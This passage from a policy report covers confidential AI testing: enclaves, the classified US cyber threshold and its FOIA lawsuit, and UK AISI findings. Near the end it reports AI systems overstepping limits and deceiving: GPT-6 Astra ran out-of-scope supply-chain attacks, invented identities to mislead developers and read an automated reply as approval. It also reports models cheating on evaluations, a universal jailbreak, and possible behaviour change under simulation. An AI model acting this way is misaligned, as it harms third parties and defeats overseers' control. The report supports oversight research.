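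Developer and tester can also both give their secrets to a third party. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed that works this way, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes the process. One group of participants submits datasets, each with a task, and another submits models. NIST keeps the data "sequestered" from the model developers so that nobody can train on it. It then runs the models on the data and publishes their scores on a leaderboard that names each model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, it protects the submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category of sensitive government information below the classified grades.

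The testbed is at an early stage and does not yet test for dangerous capabilities. It started with three tasks, in quantum science, genomics and video analysis, and results from one model. It also depends on participants accepting NIST as a neutral party. That is reasonable when a university supplies genomic data and a company supplies a model, but less so when the government is the tester, because CAISI is part of NIST.

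### Inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected environment within a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends a figure to the enclave, which outputs only who is richer and deletes both figures. In an AI evaluation, the developer sends in the weights, the government sends in the tasks, and only the agreed results come out.

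The difficulty is that neither side can look inside to check what the enclave is doing with its secret. A procedure called attestation provides the check:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
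3. The chip signs these fingerprints, and each side compares them with the ones it expects. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical program, either side can calculate the expected fingerprints itself.
4. Each side sends in its secret only if the fingerprints match, over an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.
5. When the enclave shuts down, it destroys the key to its memory, so nobody can read what it held.

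Google used this procedure to let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first such test to protect both a company's proprietary frontier-class model and another organisation's private questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one test with questions from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated both tests. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the model's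 weights and Google could not see the questions or answers.

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which one side rents the enclave, which lets it switch the enclave off but not see inside. Each side can first upload a fake version of its model or tasks so that the other can write compatible code. Both sides then upload the real versions and their code, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved. A side can black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets, and the enclave restricts those parts to a list of basic operations that cannot send data out.

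This last step did not work for Google's model, which relied on so much proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI accepted the test on those terms. An enclave's guarantee normally holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The testers still had much better protection than an ordinary interface would give them, but a government with dangerous cyber tasks would have good reason to insist on an independent cloud provider and to verify the report itself.

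An earlier pilot, run in 2024 by OpenMined with UK AISI and Anthropic, had a more independent host but no real secrets. It used an enclave in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's confidential tasks. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to moving the data and running the computation. The team behind the Gemini tests likewise found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing power.

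CAISI began its own work with OpenMined on 27 March 2026, when NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a cooperative research agreement. The partners planned to use PySyft to study how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, including for national-security reasons. The announcement covered research, to be followed by voluntary standards and recommendations, but no test of a particular frontier model.

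Enclaves might eventually make white-box testing more acceptable to developers. Tinfoil (2026), an enclave hosting company, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which testers can record a model's activations, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes, while the weights stay inside the enclave. But the largest models would need many linked enclaves, and the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about a model's design.

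The technology can also fail in more ordinary ways. The security company Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), explains that the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken the system's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to load harmful code without changing the fingerprint. Physical access is another weakness. *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post on the technology, argues that enclaves make an attack more expensive but do not stop a skilled and well-funded attacker. A state testing a valuable model has to expect such attackers.

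### What a cryptographic proof can establish

If the enclave works as intended, attestation can show that a stated test was run on a stated model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that, in a Microsoft service, an attestation policy can specify the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. If a developer secretly substituted a weaker model, the fingerprint would be different. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs, could in principle establish something similar with less trust in the hardware. Charnock and colleagues think these tools still need to become more efficient for large computations.

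Proof of this kind doesn't show that the test was good. If the tasks are too easy or have little to do with real attacks, the enclave will run them correctly and return a meaningless score. Weak elicitation can also make scores too low, and a compute threshold based on those scores will be too high even if the attestation is sound.

The proof may not cover grading either. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged which were harmful. Attestation could support the claim that the answers came from the approved software, but readers would still have to trust AVERI's judgement.

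A proof about the tested model also does not by itself establish anything about the model the public later uses, because developers may change a model considerably in the weeks before release. To show that the two are the same, a developer would have to record the fingerprint of the tested weights and let someone check it against the weights in public use. Even then, a different system prompt or new tools could make the released product behave differently.

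Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain dangerous models, because a model that altered its test environment would change the fingerprint and halt the enclave. The WhatsApp audit gives some reason for caution, because if the chip fingerprints software only as it loads, a later change will go undetected without a further check.

### Logs, corrections and the final report

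A test produces transcripts of the prompts, the model's answers and any actions it took. These can be as sensitive as the tasks, since the transcript of a successful cyber-attack shows how to carry it out. With remote access, the developer's servers may hold a copy unless the developer keeps its promise not to log. In the 2024 enclave pilot, both sides could instead review a shared log of the actions recorded in the project, and the enclave deleted its remaining data at the end.

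Deleting all records of a test protects secrets, but it makes a disputed result hard to check and an incident like the one at UK AISI much harder to reconstruct. It would be better for the testers to keep encrypted transcripts for a fixed period and for both sides to log who opens them.

The developer should then have a chance to correct errors before the report is final. It may know that a tool was broken, that a safety filter was still on, or that the testers had received an outdated version. It can also compare the findings with its own. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but METR had to trust that it was true.

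The same review gives the developer a chance to soften bad findings. A sensible contract would limit the developer's comments to factual errors and confidential details, set a deadline, and leave the conclusions to the testers. If the two sides still disagreed, the testers could keep the finding and publish the developer's objection beside it.

The parties usually need to agree before the test on what may be published. Confidential access can still lead to a public report. In 2024 the American and British institutes published an account of their joint test in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. By contrast, *Double Blind Evals* describes how AVERI tested Gemini but gives no scores. The parties also choose in advance whether the enclave releases the results to one or both of them. If only the developer received the results, the government would have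 protected its tasks without learning whether the model was dangerous.

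## The United States' classified cyber threshold and the lawsuit to see it

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the American government decides who learns how a model performed on its classified cyber test. The order directs officials to build the test, choose a threshold, and design a voluntary scheme through which developers can submit models before release. The Federal Register published the order's full three-page text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but officials have published almost nothing they wrote under it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation that works against authoritarian government, has sued four agencies to see some of those documents.

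### The terms of section 3

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

Section 3(a) requires officials to maintain a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the Director chooses the threshold, decides which models have crossed it, or does both. Mingyan Liu reads it as both in the Federation of American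 Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

Officials are to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The phrase gives a developer no right to see the results for its own models, sets no deadline, and does not include the public among the recipients.

Section 3(b) outlines the voluntary scheme, which officials call the framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help select those partners. These are organisations that get a covered model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, might use the model to find flaws in its own software before attackers do.

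If a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 October and sell it to the public in November, government access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. The order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply, whereas the European code of practice sets a minimum of 20 business days. The order sets no interval between release to partners and release to the public, and it leaves open what happens if officials find something alarming on the last day.

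Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, reports that the 30-day period replaced a 90-day review that the administration had considered earlier. The shorter period makes taking part less burdensome, but it would give officials only about 21 working days to run their tests, repeat any surprising results and help choose the partners.

Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not spell these out. A developer would have to read the framework to learn who may handle its weights, how long the government may keep them, and whether the developer may publish what officials found. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls these protections critical for developers that want to keep their models from being shared further, including in response to requests for public disclosure.

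Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This limits only what officials can claim section 3 allows. Section 5 preserves any power an agency already has under other laws, so section 3(c) does not guarantee that the government will never stop a release.

The Commerce Department used such a power ten days after the president signed the order. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive to Anthropic on 12 June that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The bureau relied on an export-control authority that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. At first, only trusted partners chosen by government agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The bureau lifted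 all the controls on 30 June.

A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework would know about that episode. Mondaq's commentary warns that participation may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national-security scrutiny and reputational damage. The directive makes this plausible, but it does not show that officials have threatened anyone for staying out.

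### A capability threshold with no compute figure

The American threshold is a level of cyber ability. Section 3 contains no FLOP figure, not even an interim one like that in Executive Order 14110. Jenner & Block's lawyers suggest that the new benchmark could signal a move away from the compute thresholds the federal government previously relied on.

If the NSA had set its threshold at 70% on the invented test described earlier, the threshold would cover the distilled model that the compute threshold missed. Officials would also not need to lower it each year as algorithms become more efficient, because it would apply to any model that reaches 70%, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

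But officials would have to test that model first, and the American order relies on developers to come forward instead of using compute to choose which models to examine. A capable model may go untested if its developer does not come forward. The developer may not know it has a reason to do so, because it cannot calculate a score on a test it has never seen.

The order's test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Executive Order 14110 had defined dangerous models more broadly.

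Because the threshold is classified, the NSA can move it without telling the public. That is useful if a new method of attack makes an old threshold too lenient, but outsiders could not tell if officials raised it to spare a particular company. Outsiders also don't know how the NSA elicits a model's abilities, so even a published passing score would not show how strict the threshold was. Developers may learn more, since a company that submits several models could narrow down the threshold from the yes-or-no answers.

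### What officials have disclosed about the framework

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had met the deadline. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Officials went through it with invited companies the next day. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026) in *Fortune*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff also took part.

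Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from people briefed on those meetings. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses risks to national security, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises further press reports that the company's own employees would have restricted access to the model during the 30 days. According to those reports, the model would stay in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who used it, and officials from several parts of the administration would review it.

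If these accounts are right, the framework is narrower than the order, which doesn't distinguish between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. If an open and a closed model got the same score on the NSA's test, the framework would cover only the closed one, even though nobody can recall the open one after release. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

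The administration has defended the secrecy by citing national security and the evolving nature of the document, according to the Daily Signal. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* gives a fuller version of the security argument, which is that some aspects of the evaluation need to remain secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. Axios pointed out that the order also does not require publication. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

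The security argument is strong for the test tasks and the threshold but weaker for ordinary procedure, such as how a company applies, how long officials keep a model, and what happens if the two sides disagree. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted in comments to the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

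The claim that the document was still changing is hard to assess. If officials revise it every month, an early version could mislead people who rely on it. But governments often publish rules and amend them later, and companies were already making decisions based on this version.

### Objections to the design

Liu's essay for the Federation of American Scientists, published on 9 October, focuses on the NSA's powers. If the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch its mistakes. Classification makes errors in the tasks, elicitation, threshold or scoring harder to find, because the outside researchers who usually criticise benchmarks can't see this one.

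Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres as the assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, and her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with clearance would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services for its own use.

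The order requires the NSA Director to consult other officials, which offers some protection against a careless decision. These officials could question a threshold they thought too high, but they all belong to the same administration and do not have to repeat any test. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. A harder problem for her proposal is that the laboratories depend on the government. The Defense Department would choose them, and some have worked with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. They would be independent of developers and could catch technical errors, but they might be reluctant to report that their sponsor had chosen the wrong threshold.

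The criteria for trusted partners are also missing. Early access to a powerful hacking model could be a commercial advantage as well as a means of defence. Liu wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs. A water company could then check whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could see which requirement it failed. The government could do this without naming the partners or revealing anything about the test.

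Conner, writing for the legal publication *Lawfare*, says it is unclear who has the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The order does not forbid such sharing, but it places American access before release to "other trusted partners", and the reported limits on employees' access suggest a model might be hard to share during the review. If the framework contains a period of exclusive American access, UK AISI might have to wait for it to end before starting its own tests. Officials could settle the question by publishing a single clause. Axios reported in August that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond.

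Secrecy may also discourage the companies the government wants to attract. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that some in the industry worried that firms without a briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. A large developer with staff in Washington can get an explanation in a meeting, but a new company may not know that it needs one.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, went further, telling Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. Secret rules are easier to apply arbitrarily, because a company treated unfavourably cannot compare its case with the text. Thierer's claim about the burden is harder to support, because the Biden order required reports from every developer above its compute threshold, while section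 3 requires nothing from any developer. He would be right only if companies felt unable to refuse, or if the hidden terms were onerous.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI, objected to the secrecy and asked for the framework's text, as did people who wanted less regulation. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), the group called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and said it could not work if only technology companies had read it.

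### The request and the suit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated 7 August, covered six kinds of record. Three concerned the framework: its complete text, the companies that had joined or that officials had considered, and the legal authority behind it. The other three concerned the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under the same order, through which AI companies and the government coordinate repairs to software flaws.

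Protect Democracy sent the request to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. It asked all four for expedited processing. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked Protect Democracy to submit the request another way. The other two did not respond to the request for expedited processing within the ten days the law allows.

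On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and, by the end of the month, to hand over the records or justify withholding them. The organisation sought the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" around the benchmarks and the threshold. It excluded the benchmarks and the threshold themselves, and said it did not want classified information.

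It gave three reasons for speed. First, Congress was deciding whether to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives legal protection to companies that share information about cyber threats and was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. Second, new models were passing through the review every few weeks, so the records would soon be out of date. Third, California legislators working on AI standards, investors, and independent evaluators were among those who had to make decisions without seeing the federal rules.

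Protect Democracy contrasted the government's silence with what was published after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. About six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, the evaluators it had invited in, published an independent analysis the same day. Independent evaluators could not tell whether the government's framework tested for that kind of failure. The OpenAI case shows that a company can release detailed safety findings quickly, though an account of a past incident reveals less about future tests than a description of those tests would.

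On 15 September the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the group now wanted the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It had dropped the broad search for every company that officials had invited or considered.

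On 30 October, ONCD replied for all four agencies with a letter and a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case. The agencies had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page.

| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
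| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration had refused to produce key documents "despite an agreement struck in September". The refusal does not by itself show that the government broke the agreement, because an agreement to narrow a search and answer by a certain date is not necessarily a promise to release what the search finds.

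Although every page was withheld, the index shows that officials were treating at least one model as covered, because the messages name partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". The earliest message is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework was complete. Officials apparently started selecting partners before they had written the procedure, at around the time they were restoring access to Mythos 5 for a limited group. The last message, from 17 September, shows that the process was still in use after the lawsuit began.

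The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Protect Democracy had also asked which law allows the government to run the two programmes. In response, the government cited only a withheld draft of the president's own order, dated 24 May, which includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If released, the draft might show whether the 90-day review was still in the plan nine days before the president signed.

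### What the four exemptions protect

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified to safeguard national defence or foreign policy. It suits the NSA's test tasks and threshold well, but Protect Democracy had asked for neither. The government applied it to the framework and to the messages about trusted partners. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model might help a foreign intelligence service choose its targets, so the exemption is at least plausible for the partners' names.

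Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy. Here the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects "cyber threat indicators", such as details of a software flaw or an attack, and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. Without this protection, details of a flaw that a company reported might be published before anyone had fixed it. It is less clear that the Act covers the withheld records, because officials wrote the framework themselves and a list of customers does not describe an attack. Individual passages might still repeat something a company shared under the Act, but the government would need to identify them.

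Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that someone outside the government supplied in confidence. The government says it derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. A developer's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and developers might stop supplying such lists if the government published them. This is the most straightforward of the claims about the messages, but it would not protect the criteria for choosing partners if officials wrote them.

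Exemption 5 protects internal government communications that an agency could also refuse to disclose in an ordinary lawsuit. The letter invokes three privileges under it:

- The presidential communications privilege protects advice to the president and the work of close advisers who prepare it.
- The deliberative process privilege protects drafts and recommendations that come before a decision, so that officials can disagree candidly.
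- Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice.

All three could apply to the draft order of 24 May, which came before the president's decision and included legal discussion. Applying them to the framework is harder. Once an agency has adopted a policy, the deliberative privilege generally no longer protects its text, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. Showing a document to outside companies can also weaken a claim that it is an internal communication. The government might answer that the 31 July version was still a draft. Forlini's report describes the companies as reviewing the "current draft" on 4 August, three days after the deadline.

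Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, filed his own request for the framework. He told the Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order had no executive privilege. Whether the privilege applies may depend on who wrote the framework and for whom. The government has a stronger argument if ONCD prepared it as advice to the president than if the agencies wrote it as instructions for companies.

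### Was the framework classified?

In August, an unnamed White House official explained why the administration would not publish the framework. "Just because things are unclassified", the official said, did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy took this as an acknowledgement that the framework was not classified. In October, the government claimed Exemption 1 for the same seven pages. According to its letter, unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

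Other evidence supports Protect Democracy's reading. The order uses the word "classified" for the benchmarking process in section 3(a) but not for the voluntary framework in section 3(b). Officials discussed the framework with staff from several companies, and nobody has reported that they limited the meetings to people with security clearance. Officials also told companies about plans for a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor. These steps would be unusual if the framework's entire text were classified, although a government can promote a programme without releasing its text.

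However, the official's remark is weak evidence on its own. The official was unnamed, spoke of "things" in general, and may have been answering a reporter's question loosely. The official also revealed nothing about the framework's contents, and American courts do not usually treat such a comment as giving up the right to withhold a document.

The August remark and the October claim could both be accurate. Most of the framework might be unclassified, except for a few passages that describe the benchmark or the threshold. Officials might have shown companies an edited version, or they might have classified the document after 3 August. Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification issued in 2009, lets an agency classify information after someone has requested it under FOIA, but only document by document and with a senior official involved. It also lets agencies classify a collection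 of facts that are harmless individually but revealing together, which could explain the claim for 28 messages about trusted partners.

Not all of these explanations justify withholding the whole framework. If only some passages are classified, the agencies should be able to black them out and release the rest under Exemption 1. According to the letter, however, no part of any record can reasonably be separated and released. That is hard to accept, because the seven pages presumably repeat some of the published order, including the 30-day period and the role of trusted partners. The phrase "grave damage" also does not reveal which classification level the government had in mind, since the 2009 order refers to "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret information and "serious damage" for Secret information.

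The document's classification marking, the date of that marking, and the name of the official responsible would settle most of this. If the document was marked on 31 July, the official's remark would have been wrong or about something else. If it was marked in September, the government would have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it, and the court could examine whether officials followed the required procedure.

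If the classification was proper, Protect Democracy would be in an awkward position, because it told the court it did not seek classified information. If the classification was improper, the government could still rely on Exemptions 3 and 5 for the framework, and the judge would have to reject those claims too before ordering full release. A judge in a FOIA case can read disputed records in private before deciding. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

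The Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISSI, offered little other information because it had by then stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

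## The British and American testing institutes: published summaries and halted reports

In 2024, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested two models, publishing their findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both institutes needed developers' consent then, and they still do, because neither can require developers to provide models. UK AISI has since published far more, and in 2026 it regularly named the models it had tested. CAISI published little about American models, and in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop issuing reports.

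### Two years of British tests, without model names

In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the first public overview of the institute's findings from testing more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. The best models completed fewer than 9% of cyber tasks suited to someone early in a security career in late 2023, and about half by 2025. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

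The institute also studied whether models help people with dangerous biology. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute's safeguard testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they tried. This took an expert ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

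UK AISI did not label any model or company in its charts, saying it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. A company choosing between those two systems therefore cannot tell which one failed in ten minutes. An attacker can't tell either, which is a good reason to withhold the names until the developer fixes the weakness, but a poor one afterwards. Even without labels, the charts place models by their public release dates, so a reader who knows the industry could guess some of the names.

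The institute withheld its methods for high-risk tasks but explained much of its statistical approach. It usually ran each task ten times per model, and it reported that human experts scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. Readers can therefore judge how precise the results are, but not whether the most sensitive tasks resemble real attacks.

UK AISI also warned that it may underestimate what models can do. It often could not fine-tune them, used less inference compute than it could have, and did not always build custom software around them. In one experiment, two weeks of work on a leading model's tools and prompts raised its cyber score by nearly ten percentage points. A shortfall of about that size made the compute threshold three times too high in the invented example.

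Nobody outside government could use these charts to calibrate a compute threshold, because a score without a model's name can't be matched to its training compute. One chart does plot how far models shift people's political opinions against their training compute, but UK AISI did not know the true compute figures for the proprietary models and used Epoch AI's estimates. Early access to a model evidently did not guarantee the institute a compute figure it could use in public.

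### Named models and a simulated attack

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is much more specific. It names Anthropic's model and compares it with named rivals on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates this would take a person 20 hours.

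Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. On average it completed 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model's results were still improving with larger budgets up to that limit. On separate expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, it succeeded 73% of the time.

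The institute also stated the limits of the test. The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office systems. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but did not claim to know how it would perform against strong defences.

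Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. But even a modest rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again after a failure. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Because UK AISI named the model and reused the test, outsiders could follow later results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot later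 released the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they show that a model anyone could download completed the attack within about four months of the first model to do so. Any regulator could use that to estimate how quickly such models catch up. The 2025 charts did not name the models, so a regulator could not have used them to make that estimate for a particular model.

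Scores from different reports still need to be compared with care. UK AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks, but Digital Watch's account of the later GPT-5.5 evaluation gives Mythos Preview 68.6%. The tasks or the runs had presumably changed. In July the institute also reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could make some scores too high.

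### GPT-6 Astra and a less flattering kind of result

UK AISI's September 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included a finding about attacks that nobody had asked for. This was more awkward than a high cyber score, which is alarming but also helps advertise the model as capable.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security exercise inside a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, even though that software was outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

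UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The institute said that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. The institute considered it possible but not established that Astra would attempt such attacks elsewhere. Help Net Security gives the rates but not the number of runs or the token budget. Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell how precise the 29.2% figure is.

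UK AISI disclosed more about cost in its next major report on OpenAI's models, published on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a better-protected simulated network for which the institute had planned no route of attack. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

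The testers had again disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. They also admitted that they had misconfigured a router, which let the model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones and made the range easier than intended. The admission is valuable because a critic who had seen only "solved in every completed run" could not have found the error.

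| UK AISI publication | Models named? | Tasks described? | Computing budget for each attempt? | Developer consulted on the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends Report, December 2025 | No | In outline, with high-risk methods withheld | For some tests | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, with a fuller account of the range in a separate paper | Yes, up to 100 million tokens | Not stated |
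| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, the scenario and the instructions | None in press coverage | Not reported |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Yes | Yes, including the network's defences | Yes, median tokens, hours and cost | Not reported |

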